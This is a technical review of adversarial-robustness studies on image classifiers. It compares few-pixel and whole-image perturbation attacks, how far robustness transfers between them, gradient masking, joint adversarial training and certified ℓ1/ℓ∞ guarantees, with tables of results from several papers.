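Kotyan and Vargas compared the two attacks on seven types of network and three defences, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. Both attacks were black-box evolutionary searches that used at most about 40,000 evaluations. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded, as reported in the 2022 journal version of the study. The last two defences simplify the image before the network classifies it.

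| Network | Accuracy without attack | 3 pixels | 10 pixels | Every value by up to 3/255 | Every value by up to 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.1% | 55% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| DenseNet | 94.5% | 43% | 78% | 68% | 74% |
| ResNet | 92.7% | 52% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| NIN | 90.9% | 62% | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| AllConv | 88.5% | 31% | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| CapsNet | 79.0% | 37% | 57% | 34% | 97% |
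| LeNet | 73.6% | 86% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 87.1% | 52% | 86% | 12% | 57% |
| ResNet, total variance minimisation | 47.6% | 12% | 24% | 4% | 14% |
| ResNet, feature squeezing | 92.4% | 49% | 78% | 63% | 74% |

Among the undefended networks other than CapsNet, the success rates of the two attacks at the largest setting differ by at most six percentage points. The networks also come in nearly the same order, with AllConv and DenseNet the hardest to fool and LeNet and WideResNet the easiest. This suggests that some property of a network affects its resistance to both attacks. The pattern is much weaker at the smallest setting, where DenseNet is the hardest to fool by changing one pixel (9% success) but only the fourth hardest by changing every value by up to one step (23%).

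CapsNet, which groups its units into capsules and routes signals between them, is the clearest exception. The ten-pixel attack succeeded on 57% of images and the dense attack on 97%. But CapsNet also resisted small dense changes unusually well. At 3/255, the dense attack succeeded on only 34% of images, half the rate for the next most resistant undefended network.

Its resistance to sparse attacks may partly reflect a weak search. The 57% comes from differential evolution, while the method that Kotyan and Vargas used for the other networks reached only 41%. That method succeeded on 39% of images with three pixels and did hardly better with ten. Even when the attacker could change up to 127 of the 1,024 pixels, the attack failed on 12 of the 100 images.

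The difference is reversed for the adversarially trained network, where the ten-pixel attack succeeds 86% of the time and the dense attack 57%. Its developers trained it on dense attacks, so this result is better evidence of how far a defence transfers than of which attack is naturally stronger.

Two attacks can have similar success rates but fool a network on different images. On the ordinary ResNet, the rates were almost equal, but Kotyan and Vargas report that for about 17% of images, only one of the attacks succeeded. That figure would have been about 27% if the two attacks' successes were unrelated, and 2% if the less successful attack had worked only on images where the other also worked.

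The rates imply that both attacks succeeded on 75 or 76 images and both failed on seven or eight. Unrelated attacks would both fail on only two or three images on average, and on seven or more in about 0.3% of samples. The two attacks therefore tended somewhat to succeed on the same images, though the match was far from perfect.

The searches also missed some perturbations, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. On the network with total variance minimisation, the attack succeeded on 16% of images when it changed one pixel but only 12% when it changed three, which could not happen with a perfect search. On the ordinary ResNet, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 12% of images in one sample and 29% in another.

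The dense search may also have missed successful perturbations. In Nakkiran's tests, PGD fooled a ResNet18 on nearly every image with a smaller budget of 8/255. But Kotyan and Vargas's own PGD attack succeeded on only 55% of images at that budget, so their ResNet may have been harder to attack with gradients. If both attacks can succeed on nearly every image at a given budget, comparing which images they fooled is no longer useful, and researchers need to compare the smallest successful change for each image.

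### Overlap under gradient attacks

Better searches found much more overlap. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked small convolutional networks on 1,000 images per dataset, combining several attacks with repeated restarts. The table gives the networks' error rates on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column counts an image if any attack under an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget succeeded. The error rates under attack include images the network misclassified even without an attack.

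| Dataset and training | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Any of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 23.3% | 61.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 27.1% | 39.6% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 6.8% | 60.5% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| Traffic signs, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 6.8% | 64.0% | 31.7% | 64.0% |
| Traffic signs, trained on all three | 8.8% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 45.2% |

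On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, allowing ℓ1 attacks as well as ℓ∞ attacks added no errors, so the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on every image where the ℓ1 attack did. In the fourth row, the ℓ1 attack succeeded on every traffic sign where the ℓ∞ attack did.

The last row is the most informative because the two error rates are nearly equal. At most 7.4% of the images were misclassified under exactly one of the attacks, compared with the roughly 42% expected if the attacks were unrelated.

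This is stronger evidence of overlap than Kotyan and Vargas found, but the attacks being compared differ less, because an ℓ1 attacker can spread the budget over many values. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, Croce and Hein set the sparsity level of each step in one of their ℓ1 attacks to 10%, or about 300 values on a CIFAR-10 picture. Their results may not hold for attacks that change only a few pixels.

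### Why falling together is weak evidence

Two attacks can succeed on the same images without using the same features. In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, for example, one classifier uses both the strong feature and the weak ones. The sparse attacker reverses the strong feature, which lowers the classifier's total by 6. The dense attacker shifts the weak features, which lowers it by 8. The dense attack therefore succeeds on every input where the sparse attack does.

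An input with little total evidence for its class is easy for any attack to push across the decision boundary. The same may be true of whole classes. Kotyan and Vargas found that birds and cats were easier to attack than frogs and trucks with both attacks, at both the smallest and largest settings. They suggest that classes with similar features lie closer to the boundary. This would explain the pattern even if the two attacks exploit different features of a bird.

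The two attacks could also share a mechanism without overlapping perfectly. Two images may require the same perturbation budget for a dense attack, but a sparse attack can succeed on the one with the more uneven gradient and fail on the other.

### Where the changes go

A dense attack changes every value, so it always includes the places a sparse attack changes. The size of the changes doesn't show which places matter most, because a sign attack usually moves all values equally far. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, had this problem when designing a defence that adds more noise to the pixels that attacks change most. They used ℓ2 perturbations because ℓ∞ perturbations were the same size everywhere and ℓ1 perturbations were so sparse that they worked poorly.

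Researchers could instead measure how much of a dense attack's effect comes from the values a sparse attacker would choose to change. Under the linear view, this share should be small. Suppose a sparse attacker closes the score gap by moving a few values across their full range. A dense attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves those values only 8/255 as far, so those changes close about 3% of the gap. If the sparse attacker could move the values across just half their range, the share would be about 6%.

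Restoring the input values that the sparse attack changes to their originals would hardly weaken the dense attack, even in a perfectly linear network such as the first section's classifier with one heavy weight. Their small contribution to the dense attack is therefore not evidence against a common mechanism.

Comparing the directions of the changes would be a better test. When the score is a weighted sum, both attackers move a value in the same direction whenever they both change it. If the attacks were unrelated, the directions would match about half the time. A high rate of matches would support the linear view even if the values changed by the sparse attacker contributed little to the dense attack's effect.

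### Sparse attacks that change different numbers of values

Comparing regions is also difficult because sparse attacks differ from one another. Cinà and colleagues ran several attacks on the same networks, and the table gives the median number of colour values that three of these attacks changed. EAD, the Elastic-Net attack, is based on ℓ1. The two networks trained to resist ℓ1 attacks come from different studies.

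| Network | σ-zero | EAD | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra data | 11 | 90 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, first network trained to resist ℓ1 attacks | 32 | 800 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, second network trained to resist ℓ1 attacks | 20 | 768 | 69 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 460 | not tested |
| ImageNet, network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks | 3 | 42 | not tested |

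SparseFool is supposed to be a sparse attack, but on two of the CIFAR-10 networks its median perturbation changed all 3,072 values, and it succeeded on only 56% and 58% of the images. EAD always succeeded, but it typically changed about a quarter of the picture on the networks trained to resist ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attack is therefore not a reliable substitute for an attack on a few pixels, so the ℓ1 results of Croce and Hein and of Patil and colleagues are limited evidence about sparse attacks.

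The number of values each attack changes also limits how much two attacks can overlap. If σ-zero changes 11 values in an image and EAD changes 90, at least 79 of EAD's values are outside σ-zero's set. A map of one attack's changes shows one way across the boundary, and other places may be equally vulnerable. Still, two random sets of 11 and 90 values would share only about 0.3 values on average, so an overlap of even four would be good evidence that both attacks had found particularly influential places.

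Modas found a qualitative link between the places changed by sparse attacks and the meaningful parts of the picture, which makes it more plausible that these places reflect features the network uses. But a dense attack on the same image might depend just as much on those parts, or it might get most of its effect from the background. We cannot tell which from the positions of the sparse changes alone.

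### Places that differ between networks

Kotyan and Vargas also tested whether images that fooled one network would fool others. They found mostly the same pattern of transfer between networks for both attacks, but few-pixel attacks transferred less well. They suggest that the positions and values of a few altered pixels are more specific to each network than small changes across the whole image are.

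Sparse attacks may transfer less well than dense ones because they exploit quirks of individual networks, while dense attacks exploit features that many networks share. Another possible explanation is that sparse attacks need precise placement. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to a neighbouring pixel, about two thirds stopped working. Two networks could rely on the same feature but be most sensitive to it at slightly different positions. A few-pixel attack might then fail on the second network, while a dense attack, which changes both positions, could still work.

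Transfer also doesn't require the attacker to search the second network. A network that hides its gradients or makes evolutionary search difficult may therefore look robust to a direct attack but still be fooled by images made for another network. Kotyan and Vargas note this advantage, though they treat transfer only as a lower limit on a network's vulnerability. Testing transfer to CapsNet is one way to tell whether it resists sparse changes or only makes effective ones hard to find.

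### Perturbations that fit each other's budgets

The most striking result on directions comes from Croce and Hein, who took perturbations that succeeded against ordinary networks under one budget and checked how many also fit within another. The table includes Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Perturbations | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
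| ℓ1 perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ perturbations within the ℓ1 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ1 perturbations within the ℓ2 budget | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 perturbations within the ℓ1 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ perturbations within the ℓ2 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the first two rows mostly follow from the budgets, so they are not strong evidence that the attacks do different things. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 budget was 2 and the ℓ∞ budget was 2/255. A dense attack that changes all 3,072 values by 2/255 makes a total change of about 24, which is 12 times the ℓ1 budget. To stay within the ℓ1 budget, it would have to leave eleven twelfths of the values unchanged, which the ℓ∞ budget does not require.

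Conversely, an ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 fits the ℓ∞ budget only if the attacker spreads it over at least 255 values. Croce and Hein point out that most of the region allowed by the ℓ1 budget also lies within the ℓ∞ budget. But successful ℓ1 perturbations tend to lie outside this shared region, because an ℓ1 attacker gains the most by concentrating the change on a few values.

The fifth row confirms how much the budgets matter. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ℓ2 budget was 0.3 and the ℓ∞ budget 0.1, so a full-sized ℓ2 perturbation had to cover at least nine values to fit within the ℓ∞ budget, and all of them fitted. For the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the minimum was 163 values, and few perturbations fitted. These two datasets have the same ratio of budgets, so the ratio doesn't explain why 0.3% fitted for the traffic signs and 16% for CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 perturbations of the traffic signs were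 evidently more concentrated.

### A shared subspace after robust training

Patil and colleagues compared directions without requiring perturbations to fit each other's budgets. They used two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, on ℓ∞ perturbations. For each network, the analysis had three steps:

1. Compute an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ perturbation for each image.
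2. Find the main directions of the ℓ2 perturbations across all images, using singular value decomposition, and rank them by how strongly those perturbations vary along them.
3. Project all three types onto these directions, and average the squared size of the projections over the images.

In the ordinary network, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations spread over nearly all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In the robust network, all three types were concentrated in the top 250 directions, beyond which the average squared projection fell below 10% of its maximum.

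This contrast fits Patil and colleagues' argument that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. If the boundary curves sharply near an image, the nearest points under the two measures may lie on parts of the boundary that face different directions.

The result is good evidence that robust training gives the three types of perturbation more in common, but weaker evidence that they point in the same direction for any one image, because two perturbations can both lie in a 250-dimensional subspace and still be at right angles. Random directions in that subspace would have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.06, compared with 0.02 in the full space.

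The 10% threshold also allows a large part of the perturbations to lie outside the top 250 directions, the subspace they appear to share. If the average squared projection onto the other 2,822 directions were 5% of its maximum, those directions would together contribute as much as 141 directions at the maximum.

The sparse perturbations may also spread widely in the ordinary network simply because their positions vary from image to image. If each perturbation changed one value and every position were equally common, the average squared projection would be the same in every direction, however flat the boundary was. The drop after 250 directions in the robust network shows that its ℓ1 perturbations did not follow this pattern. They may have favoured certain positions, or they may have become less sparse, as ℓ1 attacks often do after adversarial training.

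Smoothness could also account for some of the sharing. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations remained effective against adversarially trained networks. If all three attacks on the robust network mostly produced smooth patterns, their perturbations would share a small subspace even if the patterns for a given image differed. Comparing the perturbations image by image would show whether they actually align or are only similarly smooth.

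Cosine similarity would need a suitable baseline, because attacks that exploit the same weights can produce perturbations with low similarity. Suppose a network is exactly linear, with 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution. An ℓ2 attack follows the gradient, a dense attack uses only the gradient's signs, and a sparse attack changes the 30 input values with the largest weights by equal amounts. The cosine similarity is about 0.80 between the ℓ2 and dense perturbations, 0.29 between the ℓ2 and sparse ones, and 0.10 between the sparse and dense ones.

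### Telling the types of attack apart

Maini and colleagues' work suggests that classifiers can identify the type of a perturbation from the pattern it leaves. This alone does not show that the two attacks have separate causes, because a few isolated pixels with extreme colours look different from faint noise over the whole picture, whatever made the network fail. Such a classifier would be evidence of separate causes only if it relied on how the network processes the two attacks, and not just on how many pixels changed.

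A detector that catches both attacks isn't evidence of a common cause. Patil and colleagues describe a method by Stutz and colleagues that modifies adversarial training so that a threshold on the network's confidence can detect several types of perturbation. Low confidence may then be a response the network learned in training, even if the attacks that trigger it exploit different weaknesses.

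## Whether training against one attack protects against the other

If a network trained only on dense attacks also resists attacks on a few pixels, the simplest explanation would be that training fixed a weakness that both attacks exploit. Robustness in a network trained on both attacks would be weaker evidence for a common cause, because training could have fixed two separate weaknesses.

If the sparse attack still works after dense training, we can conclude much less about whether the two attacks share a cause, because dense training never includes changes to a pixel as large as those of a one-pixel attack. Both attacks may exploit the same feature, as in the earlier example of a network that relies on the average of 20 values, but the sparse attack can move that feature further than the dense attacks used in training did.

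### Sparse attacks on networks trained against dense ones

Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ℓ∞ attacks, then ran SparseFool on it. The network classified 82.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The median SparseFool attack changed 2.44% of the pixels, compared with 1.27% for an ordinary ResNet-18. They call this a slight change and conclude that ℓ∞ training doesn't significantly improve robustness to sparse attacks. But the attacker needed to change about 25 pixels instead of 13, which could also count as partial protection. Kotyan and Vargas's adversarially trained network showed no benefit against three-pixel or ten-pixel attacks.

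Croce and Hein tested networks trained in several ways against several attacks. The table gives accuracy on 500 pictures per dataset when the attacker may change up to 10 pixels in CIFAR-10 or 15 in MNIST. The pointwise attack, which uses no gradients, starts from a picture that already fools the network and restores as many of the original pixels as it can while still fooling the network.

| Dataset and training | No attack | SparseFool | Pointwise attack | PGD on a few pixels | CornerSearch |
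|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.4% | 57.0% | 15.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 79.9% | 57.6% | 28.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 80.4% | 60.6% | 37.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 attacks | 82.3% | 63.8% | 64.2% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 41.2% | 25.6% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ attacks | 98.5% | 96.0% | 1.6% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
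| MNIST, ℓ2 attacks | 99.0% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ0 attacks | 96.4% | 63.6% | 55.8% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

The choice of attack explains much of the disagreement in the literature. SparseFool is too weak at ten pixels to reveal how much robustness differs between training methods. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under SparseFool stays between 57% and 64% whatever the training, which makes even training directly on few-pixel attacks look almost useless. Under CornerSearch, the same networks' accuracy ranges from 2.2% to 46.0%.

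Croce and Hein conclude that ℓ2 training partly protects against ℓ0 attacks and that ℓ∞ training doesn't. This is clear on MNIST, where the most successful attack left the ℓ2-trained network with 34.0% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one with none. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of training helped a little, and the resulting accuracies of 13.8% and 10.8% differ by only 15 pictures. Neither protected nearly as well as training on ℓ0 attacks.

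### Robustness that depends on a threshold

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network looks almost immune to SparseFool and defenceless against CornerSearch. Croce and Hein took this network from Mądry and colleagues, and Tramèr and Boneh found an explanation in its first layer. Most of the filters there have very small weights, but three have a single large weight and act as thresholds, such as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\alpha\,(x - 0.3)\right)$$

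where x is a pixel's value and α a positive constant. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and the training budget was 0.3. A dense attacker therefore can't raise a black pixel far enough to switch this filter on. A sparse attacker can, by raising the pixel to 1. But at 0 the filter's gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no information about which pixels to raise.

This is called gradient masking. The network is still vulnerable, but gradient-based attacks fail to find its weaknesses. Tramèr and Boneh demonstrated it on their ℓ∞-trained network. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the network's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the network's decisions.

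The thresholds also explain how training against dense attacks can make a network easier to fool with sparse ones. CornerSearch reduced the ordinary MNIST network to 9.2% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one to 0%, and the pointwise attack reduced them to 25.6% and 1.6%. The defense learned in training works only against changes smaller than 0.3, so its failure against sparse attacks is weak evidence about why the ordinary network was vulnerable to both.

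### Large changes and faint changes

Croce and Hein's less visible attack changes few pixels, and each only slightly, so it helps to separate the effect of how many pixels change from the effect of how much each one changes. On CIFAR-10, it could change up to 100 pixels. If the colours around a mid-grey pixel have a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker can change that pixel by about 11 steps out of 255, which is close to common per-pixel limits for dense attacks.

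| Training | CIFAR-10, up to 10 pixels changed freely | CIFAR-10, up to 100 pixels changed faintly | MNIST, up to 50 pixels changed faintly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 27.6% | 49.2% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 10.8% | 50.4% | 88.2% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 13.8% | 53.2% | 80.2% |
| ℓ0 attacks | 46.0% | 34.6% | 57.8% |
| Faint sparse attacks | 5.6% | 62.8% | 93.6% |

The networks trained on dense attacks resisted faint sparse changes much better than the network trained on a few large changes. Training on faint sparse changes gave almost no protection against changes to ten freely chosen pixels. Robustness seems to transfer mainly between attacks that change each pixel by similar amounts, even if they change very different numbers of pixels. The comparison is imperfect because the ℓ0 training allowed only 20 changed pixels, while the faint attack on CIFAR-10 could change 100.

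Training against dense attacks does little to protect against one-pixel attacks, partly because a network may learn to ignore small changes to a pixel and still respond strongly to large ones.

### How the budget affects transfer

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how far such results depend on the size of the perturbations in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic deformations (which bend the picture smoothly) and changes to the frequencies used in JPEG compression. They then tested every network against 32 attacks, which covered each type at several sizes. They could make the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results by deliberately choosing mismatched ranges of sizes.

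Training against one attack can lower accuracy against others. For example, training on large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other types. This doesn't show that sparse and dense robustness conflict, because Kang and colleagues tested no ℓ0 attacks, and even their smallest ℓ1 budget was enough to turn 12 pixels from black to white.

Tramèr and Boneh's comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training is more relevant. Compared with networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks, networks trained on ℓ2 attacks did slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks but better against all other types, including ℓ1. One possible reason is that an ℓ2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. On MNIST, their ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, whereas their ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is too small to do this to any pixel.

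The dataset also has a large effect. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, found that ℓ∞ training made a CIFAR-10 network much harder to fool with ℓ1 attacks but a traffic-sign network slightly easier to fool. Tramèr and Boneh used a larger ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 (about 7.8 instead of 2), and their ℓ∞-trained network kept only 16.4% accuracy.

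### Transfer from ℓ1 training to dense attacks

The table gives Tramèr and Boneh's results on 1,000 test pictures per dataset. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 and the ℓ1 budget was about 7.8. For MNIST, the budgets were 0.3 and 10. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if every attack on it fails, including ℓ2 attacks for MNIST.

| Dataset and training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | All attacks |
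|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
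| MNIST, ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, all three, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| MNIST, all three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, training on ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against ℓ1 attacks, but training on ℓ1 attacks raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from zero to 53.4%. The ℓ1 training budget can't directly explain this protection. An ℓ1 change of 7.8 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about 0.65/255, so the network resisted uniform changes about six times as large as any its training allowed.

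This is the best evidence in these experiments for a shared remedy. But the ℓ1 attacks in training were only moderately sparse. At each step, the attacker changed between 0.5% and 20% of the values, or roughly 15 to 600 of them, so the result may not hold for training on one-pixel attacks.

On MNIST, the ℓ1-trained network had no resistance to the dense attack. The dense attack on MNIST was about 24 times as large as the largest uniform change the ℓ1 budget allows, compared with six times on CIFAR-10. This difference in relative budgets could explain at least part of the contrast between the datasets.

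### Less sparse attacks after training

The most recent evidence uses a different measure, the number of pixels an attack changes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied nine networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on four datasets. For adversarial training, they made 75% of each training batch adversarial and picked p at random between 1 and 2 for each attacked picture. They then attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

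After adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 generally changed a larger share of the pixels, in some cases almost the whole picture, which Duhme and colleagues take as a sign of robustness to sparse attacks. Their training included attacks close to ℓ1, whereas Modas and colleagues trained only on dense attacks in the SparseFool experiment, so the two experiments tested different things even though their results seem to contradict each other. A benefit against sparse perturbations is much less surprising when training includes attacks close to ℓ1, and it provides little evidence about transfer from ℓ∞ training.

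The budgets also complicate the comparison. For each network, dataset and value of p, Duhme and colleagues chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal level. Attacking a more robust network therefore takes a larger budget, and a larger ℓ1 budget usually means more changed pixels. If the ℓ1 change has to increase from 10 to 40, the minimum number of changed values also rises from 10 to 40, because no value can move by more than 1. The network is harder to fool with ℓ1 attacks, but it may have gained as much against ℓ2 attacks. Comparing how much the budgets grew at p = 1 and p = 2 would show whether the protection was specific to sparse changes.

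The number of pixels an attack changes is also a poor measure of how many it needs to change, because it includes tiny changes that may have no effect. For this reason, Duhme and colleagues also used two measures of how unevenly an attack distributes its change. But they rescaled the curves for these measures separately for each network, so the curves can't be used to tell whether attacks became less sparse overall. The pixel count also depended on the attack algorithm. On most networks, one attack designed for p = 1 changed more pixels than another run at p = 1.01.

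This problem can be large. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the ℓ1-based EAD attack changed about 90 times as many values as σ-zero, so a successful attack on a few pixels may exist even when an ℓ1 attack covers the whole picture.

### Training on both attacks

If training on one attack doesn't protect against the other, a developer can train on both. Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of doing this. For each training picture, they compute one perturbation δᵢ for each of n budgets. The network then learns from either the most harmful perturbation ("max") or all of them ("avg"):

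$$L_{\max} = \max_i L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y)$$

Both schemes protected better against the combined attacks than training on any single one, but joint training usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with networks trained for one attack each. On CIFAR-10, the specialised networks kept 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against their own attacks, so one network could have kept 66.2% against both if there were no trade-off. The "max" network reached 61.1%.

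This conflict is much milder than the one in the trade-off theorem, which limits the sum of the accuracies against the two attacks to 100%. Here the sum is 128%. Evidently, either the CIFAR-10 budgets are too small or the evidence in the pictures is too redundant for each attack to reverse everything the other leaves intact.

The remaining drop in accuracy may come partly from how networks learn. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so they made errors only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks memorise more because they fail to find features that are robust to both attacks. If that is right, a larger training set might reduce the drop, unless no such features exist.

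They also attacked the "max" network with mixtures of sparse and dense changes, giving each kind of change only a fraction of its full budget. Accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A linear classifier's accuracy would not have fallen, so the small drop supports the view that the network is nearly linear close to the pictures. When they mixed dense changes with small rotations and shifts, the accuracy of another CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

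Joint training worked much less well on MNIST. The best single-attack networks kept 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks respectively, so the ideal result against all three was 71.8%. The "max" network kept only 52.4%. This was partly due to gradient masking. Joint training also produced thresholds that block dense changes, and these masked the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks needed during training, so those attacks failed to expose the network's weaknesses. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone did not learn to mask gradients this way, even though doing so would have lowered their training error. The MNIST result is therefore partly a failure of the training method, and poor evidence that robustness to all three attacks is impossible.

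Joint training also isn't always better than training on one attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, adding ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks to ℓ∞ training helped on traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the combined error rate from 52.5% to 57.1% and the error rate on unaltered pictures from 27.1% to 35.4%. The dense attack already accounted for all the errors of the ℓ∞-trained network on CIFAR-10, so training on the other attacks could do little to reduce the combined error.

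### The cost of covering several norms

Patil and colleagues reported that training on several attacks took six to ten times as long as ordinary ℓ∞ training. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with budgets of 0.031, 0.5 and 12. Four established ℓ∞ training methods gave about 15% to 20% accuracy against the combination. A method by Maini and colleagues, which chooses among the three types at every step of the attack, reached 47%.

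Patil and colleagues tried to get most of this benefit from ℓ∞ training alone, using the noise-based defence mentioned earlier. They update the noise distribution every ten passes through the training data and classify each picture by averaging over many noisy copies of it. This raised the combined accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points and added only about 10% to the training time. On ImageNet, with budgets of 2/255, 2 and 72, a ResNet-50 reached 32% and a ResNet-101 reached 35%.

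The method builds on their finding that ℓ∞ training squeezes the different perturbations into a smaller shared subspace. Its success fits that account but doesn't confirm it. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which sometimes produces large values, so the network is also trained on changes bigger than its ℓ∞ budget. This alone could make it more robust to ℓ1 attacks.

### Guarantees for every p from 1 upwards

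Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack will fail. Croce and Hein showed that proving robustness for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets is enough to guarantee some robustness for every budget in between.

Suppose a classifier is safe against every change with an ℓ1 size of at most ε₁ and every change with an ℓ∞ size of at most ε∞. If its score is a weighted sum, it is also safe against any mixture of these changes, because two points on the same side of a flat boundary can't have the boundary between them. The mixtures fill the convex hull of the two sets, which is much larger than the sets themselves. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the largest ℓp change that always stays inside the hull has size

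$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_1^{1/p}\,\varepsilon_\infty^{1-1/p}$$

The general formula has a small correction for other ratios. For the CIFAR-10 budgets of ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, the formula gives an ℓ2 guarantee of about 0.125, compared with only 0.037 without the mixtures. The hull's guarantee also doesn't shrink as the number of input values grows.

A deep network built from ReLU units is linear within a region around each picture, though not everywhere. Croce and Hein therefore train the network to push both the decision boundary and the edges of this region away from the training pictures, measured in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once. The resulting networks could be proven robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes for 79.2% of MNIST pictures, 47.6% of traffic signs and 35.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while ordinary and adversarially trained networks could not be proven robust for any. On CIFAR-10, the training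 raised the error rate on unaltered pictures to 47.0%, about twice that of the ordinary network.

The theorem doesn't cover ℓ0 attacks in general, because ℓ0 limits the number of changes but not their size. But an ℓ1 guarantee covers a few of them. Any change to one colour pixel has an ℓ1 size of at most 3, which was the ℓ1 budget for the traffic signs. For nearly half of those pictures, the proof therefore rules out every one-pixel attack as well as every dense attack of up to 4/255. Ruling out all ten-pixel attacks the same way would require an ℓ1 budget of 30.

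The result also shows why ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks need separate protection. Proofs of robustness to both also cover the norms between them, but a proof for only one can guarantee almost nothing for the other.

### Training directly on few-pixel attacks

Training directly on ℓ0 attacks improved robustness to sparse attacks the most in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests. They trained the network on PGD attacks that changed up to 20 pixels per picture, and it kept 46.0% accuracy when CornerSearch could change up to ten. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only six percentage points, less than with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training.

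On MNIST, the benefit was much less certain. The ℓ0-trained network kept 74.6% accuracy under the type of attack used in its training but only 39.8% under CornerSearch, so it had partly learned to resist one search method. The ℓ2-trained network had never trained on an ℓ0 attack, yet it kept nearly as much accuracy, 34.0%, under the attack that was most successful against it.

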